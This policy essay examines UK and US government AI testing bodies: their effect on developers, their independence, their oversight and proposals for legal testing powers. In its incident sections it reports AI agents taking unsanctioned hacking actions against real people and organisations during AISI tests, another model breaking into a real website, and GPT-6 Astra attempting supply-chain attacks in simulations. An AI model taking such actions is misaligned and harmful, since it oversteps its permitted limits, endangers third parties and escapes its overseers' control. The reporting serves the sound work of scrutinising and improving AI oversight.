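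A company's record on other voluntary promises is some guide to how it will treat test results. In the Seoul commitments of May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety policies, and four more joined later. By December 2025, 12 companies had published such policies, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR. If all 12 were signatories, that is 60% of the 20.

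The 12 include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI, so most of the large American developers had kept the easiest part of the promise. AISI and CAISI have also tested open-weight models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai, which are not among the 12.

METR's count does not show whether companies follow their policies. A company can publish a policy quickly, and anyone can check that it exists. Stopping a launch because a model has crossed a dangerous threshold is a much greater sacrifice, and outsiders may never learn that the threshold was crossed. The 60% figure therefore probably overstates how often companies would keep a promise that required such a sacrifice.

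Some developers may give AISI no access. Granados Hernández names OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as companies with agreements, and Beaumont adds that the government's memorandum with the Canadian developer Cohere includes a commitment to work with AISI. Meta and xAI took part in the Bletchley meeting on testing in 2023 but appear in neither account. Unless they have private arrangements, AISI can test their models only after release.

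### What would have happened without the test

The fourth premise concerns what would have happened without the test, and it is hardly documented. NIST credits its centre with security improvements, and Beaumont writes that AISI's work helped to "drive concrete mitigations", but neither shows what the developer would have done alone.

A developer might well have found the same flaw without AISI. The large companies have their own red teams and hire outside ones, and independent researchers regularly publish new jailbreaks. Once a product is on sale, millions of users can also come across flaws. In many cases AISI may have brought a repair forward by some weeks, which still matters if an attacker would have used the flaw in that time.

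Anthropic decided to keep Mythos Preview from the public before AISI published its alarming test results, so the published evaluation cannot have caused that decision. Anthropic announced the restriction along with the model on 7 April, citing its own fears about hacking, and AISI published its results six days later. However, AISI had access to the model and may have shared findings privately before the announcement.

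Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without AISI's involvement, but comparing the flaws that emerged later with those in earlier models would not isolate the effect of AISI's testing. American government testers did have Mythos 5.1, and only vetted partners could use it, so a difference could have several explanations, and one model is too small a sample.

The premise is most plausible for flaws that only someone with secret government knowledge could recognise. AISI cannot easily publish such cases, so the public may never see its best evidence.

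### From repair to lower risk

A fix may reduce the risk less than it appears to. The developer might block the exact wording of an attack but leave a close variant working, or an attacker might switch to a weaker model.

The time AISI's experts needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from ten minutes for one model to more than seven hours for another. This is the most encouraging evidence, and it fits the claim that developers respond to testing. However, the comparison covers only two models, and companies were also strengthening their defences for other reasons.

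Warnings to defenders have a similar problem. Security experts widely cited the Mythos Preview results, according to The Star, so the findings reached people who could use them. But the citations don't show that any hospital replaced its old software. The Commons committee noted that finding new vulnerabilities protects key services only if somebody can identify the affected systems and install the fixes.

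AISI's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell, wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham on 29 November 2026, and his office published the letter the next day. The institute warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof that they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

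Burnham called for an international agreement in 2027 to keep AI working for humanity's benefit. The letter strengthened his argument but probably did not change his mind, because he had already set out plans for safety principles and standards at the United Nations in September.

### When guidance becomes expected practice

Fixing flaws one model at a time is slow, so AISI also wants to influence how companies develop models. In its plan of 12 October 2026, it set out the technical practices and controls it considers most urgent, and invited developers to help turn them into best practice. It wrote that it "is not seeking to mandate requirements", but that the results of this work could later inform formal technical standards.

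Guidance like this can become hard to ignore even if the law does not change. If several leading developers adopt a practice, customers and insurers may ask the others why they have not. Auditors need criteria and may borrow them from a respected public body. Six companies have promised the White House that they will hire auditors by the end of 2026, so they will need such criteria soon. If a model causes serious harm, a court may ask whether the developer took the precautions that competent companies normally take.

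Publishing safety policies has already moved much of the way from optional practice to legal duty. Before the Bletchley summit, the British government encouraged frontier developers to publish theirs, and its *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) offered non-binding examples of good practice. Companies made the Seoul pledge in 2024. Since January 2026, just over two years after the British guidance, California has legally required large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks. The guidance was only one of many influences on this change.

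The practice that spread in this example was publishing a document, which developers can do without giving up control over a release. Accepting a government tester's judgement would mean giving up some of that control, so developers have a much stronger reason to resist such a norm. Companies that help write the guidance may also steer it towards what they already do.

AISI's guidance also competes with other voluntary commitments. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026) describes a voluntary document from the White House and leading companies as a path towards a standard for self-regulation. In early December, Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft signed the ten Dumfries House Principles, drafted by the Ditchley Foundation, a British non-profit. *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* (LaCasse) reports that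 negotiations began two months earlier, after a meeting called by King Charles. A developer can point to whichever set of promises is easiest to keep. AISI's guidance will have more effect if it is specific enough for an auditor to tell whether a company has followed it.

### Records that would settle the question

AISI or CAISI could find out with fairly little effort whether its tests change what developers do. It would need to keep the same few records for every model it tests before release.

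| Record | Question it would answer |
|---|---|
| A sealed list of the weaknesses the developer already knows about | Which findings were new? |
| The dates of each report and of the release | Did the developer have time to act? |
| The developer's response, including any decision to do nothing | Did it act? |
| A second test, on the released version | Did the repair work? |
| Later incidents involving the same weakness | Did the risk fall? |

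The sealed list would be especially informative, because it would also allow a rough estimate of how many weaknesses both sides had missed. Biologists use the same method to estimate the size of animal populations. Suppose the developer lists 40 weaknesses and the testers independently find 20, of which 10 are on the developer's list. Half of the testers' findings are then new. The developer seems to catch about half of all weaknesses, so the estimated total is

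(40 × 20) / 10 = 80

Together the two sides have found 50 weaknesses, which leaves about 30 that neither has found. The true number is probably higher, because both sides tend to find the easy ones first. That makes their lists overlap more and the estimated total too low.

The list would still not show what the developer would have found a month later. Testers could withhold a few randomly chosen minor flaws for a short time and count how many the developer fixed without help. Withholding a dangerous flaw would be irresponsible, so the uncertainty would remain greatest in the most important cases.

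AISI could publish yearly totals of new weaknesses and of how many developers repaired before release, without naming companies or describing attacks. A repair rate of 90% would be good evidence for voluntary testing, and a rate of 30% would be good evidence against it.

The incident records would be the hardest to collect. In March 2026, Narayan answered a parliamentary question about how AISI systematically receives information on AI incidents in critical national infrastructure. He said that close collaboration with industry enabled information-sharing, but he did not name any reporting system.

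## How independent the bodies are, and who checks them

Most of what the public knows about government testing comes from the testing bodies and the companies whose models they test. How much to trust these accounts depends partly on who could have influenced them.

A testing body is *independent* of a person or organisation if they cannot change what it finds or reports. It can be independent of a company and still take instructions from a minister, so the table separates four kinds of independence and lists what would count as evidence of each.

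| Kind of independence | Evidence that would support it | AISI | CAISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| From developers | It publishes damaging findings about companies whose cooperation it needs | Several reports on named models in 2026 | Most published assessments are of Chinese models |
| From ministers | It publishes findings ministers would rather not see, and they cannot easily punish it | Disclosed its own failure in August 2026, but has no legal protection | The commerce secretary sets its priorities, and it has no legal protection |
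| From other governments | Its work continues when a foreign government objects | The US interrupted its access in September 2026 | No known interference |
| In deciding what to publish | A public rule sets out who may delay or cut a report | No public rule | No public rule |

A testing body does not need to be independent in everything. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee argued that a government "accountable to Parliament" must decide which risks society should accept. AISI's staff can be free to report that a model is able to break into a company's network, while the government decides whether the country should accept that risk.

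### Ministers and foreign governments

AISI's staff are civil servants, and ministers moved the institute to the Cabinet Office in July 2026 without needing anyone's consent. The November letter from AISI's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell, to the prime minister is weak evidence of independence, because their warning supported a position he already held and his office published the letter.

The disclosure of AISI's failed hacking test in August 2026 is better evidence, because it embarrassed the government that runs the institute. But AISI declined interview requests from Scientific American, and the government did not make its staff available, according to the magazine's *AI agents went rogue again*.

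CAISI is more exposed to political direction. Its tasks include defending American interests abroad, and it renegotiated its agreements with developers to fit the commerce secretary's instructions. It has also repeatedly found that Chinese models trail American ones, a result the administration welcomes. The finding is probably right, because AISI reached the same conclusion about Kimi K3 in their joint assessment and has measured a similar lag in its own tests.

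The American hold on AISI's access showed that another government can interrupt the institute's work, though there is no sign that one has ever changed its conclusions. Cavanaugh and Camilleri think AISI could be an "honest broker" between countries on technical questions because it belongs to neither AI superpower. The idea has some appeal, but China might reasonably ask how neutral AISI can be when it can see the best models only if the US government allows it.

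### The capture argument

Economists call a public body *captured* when it serves the industry it is supposed to watch. The argument that voluntary testing leads to capture has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The testing body depends on developers' goodwill for access to their models.
2. Harsh findings put that goodwill at risk.
3. So the body will soften its findings or keep them private.

The first premise is true of closed models but not of open-weight ones. If goodwill were the main influence on testing bodies, they should be noticeably harsher in public about open-weight models. CAISI's published assessments fit that pattern, but they could also be explained more simply by the politicians it answers to wanting to know about China. AISI does not fit the pattern, because in 2026 it published unwelcome findings about both Anthropic and OpenAI.

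The conclusion also holds only if staff care more about keeping access than about speaking plainly. Many of them took a pay cut to work on AI risks, so at least some would probably object to hiding one. Their managers may see things differently, since losing a major developer's cooperation would damage the whole institute.

### Has criticism cost AISI its access?

Outsiders can check, at least roughly, a prediction that follows from the second premise. On 4 August, AISI disclosed what Anthropic's Mythos 5 had done during its tests. Four weeks later, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without first giving it to AISI.

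The capture argument predicts that sequence, but pressure from the American government could also explain it. In *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, Kelly (2026) counted the White House hold as the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model. The second refusal followed a government request, so it is weak evidence that Anthropic resented the criticism. Anthropic also kept working with the institute on the incident, and on 23 October they published separate analyses of Mythos 5's behaviour that linked to each other.

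OpenAI's case is clearer. On 28 September, AISI reported in *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) that the model attempted such attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5. Constantin (2026) reports that it ran them in 29.2% of AISI's simulations. AISI published its findings four days after the White House's request became public, when it had most reason to avoid annoying an American company.

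OpenAI does not seem to have retaliated. On 1 December AISI published *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), which covers OpenAI's next model with its safeguards against hacking disabled, so OpenAI was evidently still giving AISI special access. This is only one case, but it counts against the second premise.

After the July incident, however, OpenAI (2026) announced a review of its approach to outside testing, including how it assesses requests to lower safeguards or allow internet access. A review was sensible, but it also means the company is reconsidering the conditions under which others may examine its products, and strict conditions could make a test less informative.

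### What happens before publication

A testing body could soften its report after a developer reads a draft. AISI told OpenAI about the July incident on 3 August, one day before publishing, which left OpenAI little time to argue about the text. That was an emergency, and for ordinary test reports, neither AISI nor CAISI has disclosed whether developers may ask for changes, delay publication or prevent it.

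METR, the private evaluator, is more open about this. In October 2026 it reviewed part of a risk report by Anthropic. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) state at the top of *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. They say that Anthropic redacted nothing and that its feedback led to minor changes but did not alter their conclusions. They also say they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report.

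A veto seriously limits independence, but METR's readers at least know about it. AISI and CAISI could make a similar disclosure in every report without giving attackers useful information.

A testing body can also protect a company by leaving out its name. Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute* counted only two detailed published evaluations, while another exercise had covered 22 anonymised models. AISI has since become much more willing to name the models it tests, such as Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

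AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before the model's release but published its finding about the model's attacks 25 days after the release. Readers cannot tell whether staff needed the time to write a careful report or waited out of courtesy to OpenAI.

The published criticism disproves the strongest version of the capture argument, that AISI never embarrasses a company that gives it access. A weaker version could still be true, because the public would not know about findings that AISI chose not to publish. AISI could make this easier to check by publishing how many models it tests each year and how many of those tests lead to a public report on a named model.

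Much less information is available about CAISI. When it announced new agreements with developers in May 2026, Cybersecurity Dive reported that outsiders did not know what testing standards it would use. Without knowing those standards, outsiders cannot tell whether CAISI applied them leniently.

### Staff who move between the two sides

By February 2024 the British institute had recruited leaders from Google DeepMind. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of its American counterpart, joined Anthropic after leaving government. Rishi Sunak, who founded the British institute while prime minister, became an adviser to Anthropic and Microsoft in 2025.

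Staff moves between developers and testing bodies are hard to avoid because few people have the skills, and a developer's former employee knows where to look for its mistakes. But a tester may go easy on a former employer, or on a company that might offer the next job. Shares are a further problem, because a researcher who leaves a developer may still own shares in it worth more than many years of a civil servant's pay.

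General rules for government staff cover some conflicts of interest. British civil servants must declare relevant interests, and for a period after leaving they may need permission to take certain jobs. Ian Hogarth, an investor in AI companies, agreed to sell his holdings in firms building foundation models when he became chair of the taskforce that preceded AISI. In the United States, it is a crime for federal employees to work on matters in which they have a financial interest, unless they qualify for an exemption or waiver.

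These rules were not written for testing bodies, and departments usually apply them in private. AISI could publish a yearly count of staff who joined from developers, left to join them, or stepped aside from a test because of a conflict of interest. This would show how large the problem is without identifying anyone.

### Why testers want to be close

Supporters of the present arrangement reply that the tests are good because the testers work closely with the companies. AISI began testing OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in May 2025. *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes meetings about once a week and special configurations of the models that let the testers probe particular weaknesses. This work led to the GPT-5 repairs. A tester with only a customer account could publish freely but would have found less to report.

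This is a good argument for frequent technical contact, but not for letting the same relationship determine what the public is told. A government can let engineers work closely with the company while someone else oversees their independence and decides what to publish. Britain has tried this with a company it trusted far less than OpenAI.

### The Huawei centre

In 2010 the Chinese telecoms manufacturer Huawei opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre in Banbury, under an agreement with the British government. Staff examined Huawei's equipment and source code for weaknesses that could endanger British networks. Huawei paid for the centre and employed its staff, who needed British security clearance.

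In 2013 Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee, which can see secret material, complained that Huawei was more or less policing itself. The government responded by setting up an oversight board in 2014. A senior British cybersecurity official chaired it, a Huawei executive was his deputy, and other members came from government and the telecoms industry. Each year outside auditors checked whether the centre operated independently of Huawei's headquarters, and the board published a report.

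Some of these reports were severe. In 2018 the board wrote that it could give only limited assurance that the risks to national security were under control. In 2019 it reported serious and systematic defects in Huawei's software engineering, and no material progress on the problems it had raised the year before. The centre also struggled to confirm that the code it inspected matched the software running in British networks. AISI has a similar problem, because the pre-release snapshots it tests may differ from the models that companies release.

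The reports gave telecoms companies and ministers detailed evidence that they could discuss openly. Huawei promised to spend $2 billion over five years on better engineering, but the board's 2020 report still offered only limited assurance. That year ministers decided to remove Huawei from Britain's 5G networks, citing new American sanctions on its chip supply rather than the centre's findings.

A company can pay for its own examination and still receive harsh public reports, as Huawei did. Huawei had strong reasons to tolerate them, because it would probably have lost its British customers if it had left the arrangement. Taxpayers fund AISI, but an AI developer can stop cooperating with it and still sell in Britain, so the developer has more power over its tester than Huawei had.

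AISI could still have an oversight board like the one Britain set up for Huawei. The board's members would need security clearance, and developers should hold at most a minority of the seats. Every year, the board could ask whether anyone had pressed AISI to change or withhold a finding, and publish the answer. Britain set up the Huawei board without a statute, so ministers could do the same for AISI.

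### When AISI's own test went wrong

The July 2026 incident raised the question of who checks AISI's own testing. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, staff ran the hacking test 122 times on seven models and later identified 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of those runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. AISI found no evidence that they caused harm.

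The activity began on 25 July. AISI's general security monitoring detected it on 28 July, and staff stopped the tests within about an hour. AISI had no dedicated real-time monitoring of the test runs. Such monitoring would probably have detected the problem sooner.

AISI accepted part of the blame. Its staff had given the agents internet access, switched off the developers' hacking filters, and not told the agents what was forbidden online. Setup mistakes also made some runs harder than intended, but agents broke the limits in some correctly configured runs too. AISI admitted that it had accepted the risk of internet access with earlier models and was too slow to reconsider as models improved.

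Later on the day it found the problem, AISI disabled all users' access to the models and briefed the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), according to Out-Law's *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents*. AISI published a summary and a 35-page technical report a week later, on 4 August.

Outside experts disagreed about how badly AISI had behaved. Ciaran Martin, the NCSC's founding chief executive, told Scientific American, "You just don't test without monitoring." Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation company Apollo Research, called the experiment "good science and reasonable practice" and approved of the disclosure, but agreed that monitoring should have been in place from the start. Cavanaugh and Camilleri describe Apollo as part of the ecosystem around AISI, so Hobbhahn's praise deserves slightly less weight than his criticism.

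Private testers made serious mistakes that month too. Irregular, a security company that tests models for OpenAI, accidentally connected its tests to the internet, and a model broke into a real website. Poor containment was therefore a problem across the field, but a government body that advises others on sealed test environments should have been among the first to notice it.

AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests and promised tighter controls on internet access, live monitoring, and a review of how it designs tests and their environments. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 1 October 2026) reported that AISI had made these changes with support from the NCSC and could resume most evaluations. The tests of GPT-6 Astra's behaviour published that autumn used one safer method. Other AI models simulated the whole environment, so nothing GPT-6 Astra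 did could reach a real system.

In August AISI also said that it intended to work with METR on an independent review, and that the two were still deciding its scope. AISI's list of publications up to late October does not include the review. METR has the necessary expertise, but it has presented work jointly with AISI and relies on the same developers for access. The review might be more convincing if the team also included someone from outside the field, such as an investigator of industrial accidents.

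Most of the published investigation so far has come from organisations with something at stake. AISI could look better by stressing the models' behaviour, and Anthropic by stressing the flawed test. This provides a partial check, since each had a reason to point out what the other left out. But neither had much reason to ask whether anyone should run such tests on the open internet.

### Parliament, auditors and information law

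Parliamentary committees can question ministers and officials in public and have some influence on policy. One committee's complaint led to the Huawei oversight board. In November 2026 the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, which includes MPs from three parties, published the most detailed recent parliamentary report on frontier AI safety. The committee praised AISI's expertise but criticised the government for relying on voluntary cooperation.

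But that committee's formal job is to examine the business department, and AISI is now in the Cabinet Office. It can still hold an inquiry into AI, as it has before, but no committee might regularly check AISI's spending and management. Ordinary committees also do not normally see secret test results. The Intelligence and Security Committee could be better placed to oversee AISI's classified work, although its main job is to oversee the intelligence agencies.

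Committees often learn of decisions only after ministers have made them. Kyle (2025) explained AISI's change of name to the chair of the Commons science committee in a letter dated ten days after he announced it. Ministers can also fail to keep promises to a committee. According to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*, the government promised to put the institute on a statutory footing, but it had not done so by December 2026.

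Individual members of Parliament can ask written questions, with mixed results. In October 2025 a member of the House of Lords asked whether AISI would get binding regulatory functions. According to the UK Parliament record, Baroness Lloyd answered for the government by describing AISI's research and repeating the policy of regulating AI at the point of use.

The National Audit Office audits the accounts of British government departments and examines whether they spend money well. It has a legal right to see the documents it needs, which makes it potentially one of AISI's strongest outside checks. It could examine whether AISI tests the right models quickly enough, or whether developers fix the problems testers find. It is not allowed to question the merits of government policy, so it could not recommend compulsory testing. In the United States, the Government Accountability Office and the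 Commerce Department's inspector general could examine CAISI in much the same way.

Members of the public can request information from AISI under the Freedom of Information Act, which applies because AISI is part of a government department. A journalist could ask for its agreements with developers, or for a list of the models it has tested. AISI could refuse under several exemptions. Some, such as the one for commercial interests, require officials to weigh secrecy against the public interest in disclosure. Information from GCHQ, which includes the NCSC, is exempt without any such test.

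The applicant can challenge a refusal before the Information Commissioner and then a tribunal. American law gives similar rights over CAISI's records, with exemptions for classified material and confidential business information. Requests under these laws are unlikely to produce the details of a dangerous test, and probably should not. They are more likely to produce the terms of the access agreements, such as whether a company may veto a report, because those terms would be of little use to an attacker.

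## Should a testing body have legal powers?

Better oversight would show the public how a testing body uses its access to AI models, but it would not give the body access to a model that a developer wants to withhold. Several British institutions have concluded that securing such access requires a law. They want different laws, and politicians who call for "powers for AISI" may mean any of four proposals.

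### Four proposals that sound alike

| Proposal | What the law would do | What would remain voluntary |
|---|---|---|
| Statutory footing | Protect the body's existence, independence and funding | All access to closed models |
| Compulsory access | Require developers to let the body test their models | Whether and when to release a model |
| Release power | Let the body delay or block a release | Any help beyond the legal minimum |
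| Separate regulator | Let another authority act on the body's findings | Access, unless the regulator can compel it |

A statutory footing would give AISI less security than it seems to, because Parliament votes on departments' funding every year and any later Parliament can repeal an act. A government could still run AISI down, but it would have to do so openly.

**Compulsory access** needs the most careful drafting. The law would have to define which developers it covers, which version of a model they hand over, how early and for how long. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) raises the harder question of whether the duty covers only the base model or also an agent with tools, login details and network access. If it covered only the base model, a developer could comply and then sell an agent that nobody outside the company had tested.

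A release power requires agreement on what level of risk is unacceptable, but an access power does not. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's November 2026 list of gaps in British law has separate entries for access to models and the "power to stop".

A **separate regulator** could use AISI's tests as evidence and take the decisions itself.

UK ministers have already proposed legislation for one narrow kind of testing. In November 2025 they proposed designating "approved testers", such as the Internet Watch Foundation, to inspect AI models for weaknesses that could let people create child sexual abuse images, according to MLex's *AI developers to face new UK testing rules* (2025). The proposal was partly meant to protect the testers, since making such an image is normally a crime even in a safety test. The case for a law was easy to make because everyone agreed on the harm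 and the images were already illegal. There is no similar agreement on how good at hacking a model should be allowed to be.

### A protected tester or a new regulator

The Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, wants AISI to be established in law but without enforcement powers. Its 2024 paper *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right*, written with people from industry, universities and civil society, recommends making AISI an arm's-length body with "operational freedom and limited political control". The paper opposes making AISI a regulator because that would undermine the trust on which AISI's work with companies depends.

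The paper suggests the National Data Guardian, who advises on the use of patients' data, as a model. The Guardian is independent of the health department by law and produces guidance, while the Information Commissioner handles enforcement. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, an earlier government advisory body, was supposed to become independent but never did, and according to the paper this made it less effective.

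In July 2026 the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches data and AI, called for a dedicated regulator that could compel access for testing, set conditions for public release and intervene when it found harm. MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026) summarises the Institute's complaint that AISI has world-class technical skill but no connection to regulatory action, so identifying a risk does not lead to preventing it.

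These two positions are fairly close, because the Tony Blair Institute accepted that a new regulator for frontier AI "may eventually be needed" and reported disagreement about when. Its case for waiting relied partly on the judgement that the systems of 2024 posed limited cyber and biological risks. AISI's later results on hacking make that judgement out of date. The argument for keeping the tester and the regulator apart does not depend on that judgement. With a dedicated regulator, AISI could go on testing without having to issue fines.

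Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights wants a body with a still wider remit. In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), it complains that no single body coordinates AI regulation, and that developers are too free to pass liability on to the often weaker organisations that use their systems. Woollacott (2026), in *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*, reports that the committee wants an oversight body "with teeth" for the whole AI supply chain. The committee's concerns include facial recognition, deepfakes and the profiling of prisoners. A regulator responsible for all of these might have little time for frontier models.

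### How the British government has defended voluntary testing

Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, has repeatedly had to defend the voluntary system. In the Commons on 20 May 2026, the Labour MP Anneliese Dodds said that AISI's testing had not prevented xAI's Grok from producing over 3 million sexualised images, and asked whether the approach needed a review. Narayan replied that some of those images were already illegal and that the government would enforce the law, according to the record republished by Westminster Brief.

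Dodds's example does not support the case for compulsory access very well. No public account shows that AISI tested that version of Grok, and such images are at most a small part of its work. Access would have helped only if somebody also had the job of looking for the problem and the power to act on it.

On 8 July Narayan told Parliament that legislation could eventually form part of the government's approach. He added that AISI already had early access to recent core models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI, eWeek reported. Around the start of August he told Reuters that "of course, we will look at" regulation if it later seemed useful, but that he did not want to end up "obsessing only with the mechanism". IT Pro's *Reports* quotes him calling Britain's early access "really, really unique" and shared only by the US.

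The argument is that a law adds expense and friction without any benefit if the testers get the models anyway. That was a fair point in July about the three companies he named, though it did not cover developers such as Meta and xAI. Four weeks after the IT Pro article, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without giving it to AISI.

Narayan (2026) made a different argument after AI agents broke out of several tests that summer. He told MPs, in *Artificial intelligence update*, that every incident had arisen in a testing or development environment, and that existing good security practice would "almost certainly" have prevented them. This supports better practice more than it supports leaving practice voluntary, since OpenAI and AISI were both free to follow that practice and did not. But he identified a limit on some of the proposals, which is that a power over releases would not have stopped any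 of these incidents, because none began with a product launch.

By autumn, ministers sounded more willing to act. On 23 September, Narayan (2026) wrote to Liam Byrne, chair of the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, that he was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". In the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), published on 12 October, he promised to "legislate wherever necessary". He also told developers not to release a system if they could not adequately control its risks, though no British law requires them to comply.

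On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told MPs he wanted people to see the day as "the start of a new conversation about AI". Byrne (2026), in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, says Burnham set out new principles for AI safety, many of which the committee's report had already proposed.

### Bills and amendments at Westminster

In late 2024, the government was drafting a frontier AI bill. Press reports at the time, cited by the Tony Blair Institute, said the bill would make companies' safety commitments legally binding and turn AISI into an arm's-length body. The government had not introduced a frontier AI bill by early December 2026.

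Ministers have instead tried to add AI to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which mainly aims to protect essential services such as hospitals and power companies. In August they proposed letting a senior minister order companies in critical sectors to stop buying from a particular supplier or to remove its products. The proposal adapts the powers Britain used against Huawei, but would also let a minister keep the supplier's name secret (Martin, 2026, *UK government seeks powers to secretly block risky tech suppliers*). Such an order controls who uses a product in Britain but cannot stop anyone from releasing it. In early September, Howse (2026, *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill*) reported that ministers were also exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that posed serious risks to national security.

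On 19 October the government tabled a further amendment, and descriptions of it differ. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* presents it as a way to learn how AI security incidents happen and prevent repeats, with secondary legislation and a consultation to follow. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reads it much more broadly, as letting ministers inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems, make them run their own tests, and sanction those that refused. If a power company used a model, the model's developer could come within the law as a critical supplier.

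If Smith is right, this is the closest Britain has come to compulsory access. The power would depend on an essential service using the model, so it might not apply to a model before launch, when testing is most useful. The secondary legislation will matter more than the clause. Smith also objects that ministers added the clause at the last substantive stage for amendments, which left Parliament about a day to examine it. That is a serious objection for a power as broad as the one she describes.

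Backbenchers have asked for more drastic measures. In September, Labour MP Alex Sobel brought forward an Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill to ban the development of superintelligent AI, as a first step towards international rules. More than 70 MPs and peers asked Burnham to support it (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). The government replied that a ban was not the "right approach", and Figueiredo (2026), in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*, thought the bill unlikely to become law. Although the bill is not about testing, it would make testing more important, because somebody would have to judge when a system was approaching the forbidden level.

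Peers have also called for emergency powers, including an "AI kill switch", according to *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* (Kelly, 2026). Sobel had proposed similar powers in June in the amendment *“Last-resort” powers in respect of data centres and AI models* (2026). It defines an emergency partly as a breach or failure of important computer systems caused or worsened by an AI system in a data centre, so a minister could act only once something had gone wrong. The switch would also affect only a small part of most frontier models' computing, since Britain hosts about 4% of the world's AI computing capacity, according to *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access* (Oxford Martin School, 2026).

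### Proposals in the United States

American legislators have proposed both the mildest of these laws and some of the strictest. In 2024 a Senate committee approved the Future of AI Innovation Act, and a House committee approved the AI Advancement and Reliability Act. Each bill would have written the American institute into law while leaving developers free to refuse testing. Neither became law, so the commerce secretary was able to reshape the institute in 2025 without asking Congress.

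Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed compulsory testing in September 2025. Their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would require developers of advanced AI systems to join a testing programme at the Department of Energy. Developers that deployed a system without joining would face fines of at least $1 million a day. Congress has not passed the bill.

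Anthropic circulated its own draft bill, which Politico published on 16 October 2026. The Next Web reported that, under the draft, the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and that the companies' evaluators would not need a licence. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill before Congress. The court requirement would protect developers from the kind of sudden order Anthropic received in June, but the standard is very demanding because a test of a model's abilities can rarely show that a catastrophe is imminent.

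Others would create a new authority. Faegre Drinker's *Artificial Intelligence Briefing* (2026) mentions a report that the White House might consider an independent AI regulator, and a call from Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, for a dedicated body to oversee frontier AI. Hassabis also wanted a US-led global framework for testing, according to IT Pro. Under a single American-led system, companies would not face a different test in every country, but Britain would depend on Washington about as much as it does now.

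### The argument for compulsion

The main argument for legal powers has three premises:

1. A developer that consents to testing can withdraw its consent.
2. The public's protection from severe risks should not depend on the consent of the company creating them.
3. A law can secure access when consent fails.

Nobody seriously disputes the first claim. The hold on British access in September 2026 confirmed it, although a foreign government had asked the companies to stop giving access.

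The second is a moral claim that most people already accept in other industries. They don't think a drug company should choose whether a regulator sees its trial results, for example. A defender of voluntary testing can accept the principle but deny that it applies yet, either because frontier models are not dangerous enough or because testing does too little to reduce the danger. The first objection has become harder to believe since models began to take over defended test networks. The objection about testing is more serious, because there is still little evidence that tests change what developers do, and forcing a company to take part in a test would not protect anyone if the test changed nothing.

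In Britain, the third premise is the weakest. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee points out that firms in the United States and China develop most of the leading models, and describes those firms as beyond the UK's "jurisdictional reach". Legally, this is too pessimistic, because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London and a country can set conditions for any company that sells there. The British data protection regulator already supervises OpenAI and Anthropic.

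The political difficulty is greater, because a British act that can compel a reluctant company still cannot override an American export control. The Oxford Martin School reports that in July 2026 another committee, the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, warned that even Britain's allies might prove unreliable suppliers of technology.

### Four objections

**Compelled access may be shallower than voluntary access.** A company that has to cooperate can do only what the law requires. AISI's tests of OpenAI's safeguards involved weekly meetings and specially configured models, which would be hard to require by statute. But a legal minimum does not prevent a company from offering more, and it would help most with developers that now offer nothing. The objection is strongest if companies respond to a legal minimum by offering no more than that. Europe will provide evidence on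 this, though the EU AI Office has had its enforcement powers only since August 2026.

Because Britain is a small market, developers might launch there late, or not at all, to avoid its tests. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI which found that developers delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK, compared with the US. The figure for the EU was 11%. She blames "regulatory friction". However, Britain had no frontier AI law, so its 7% must have other causes, such as privacy law or a company's own priorities. If the whole difference between Britain and the EU came from Europe's stricter rules, those rules affected about four releases in every 100. That is a small share, but it still matters, particularly if one of the four is a model that defenders need to find flaws in their software.

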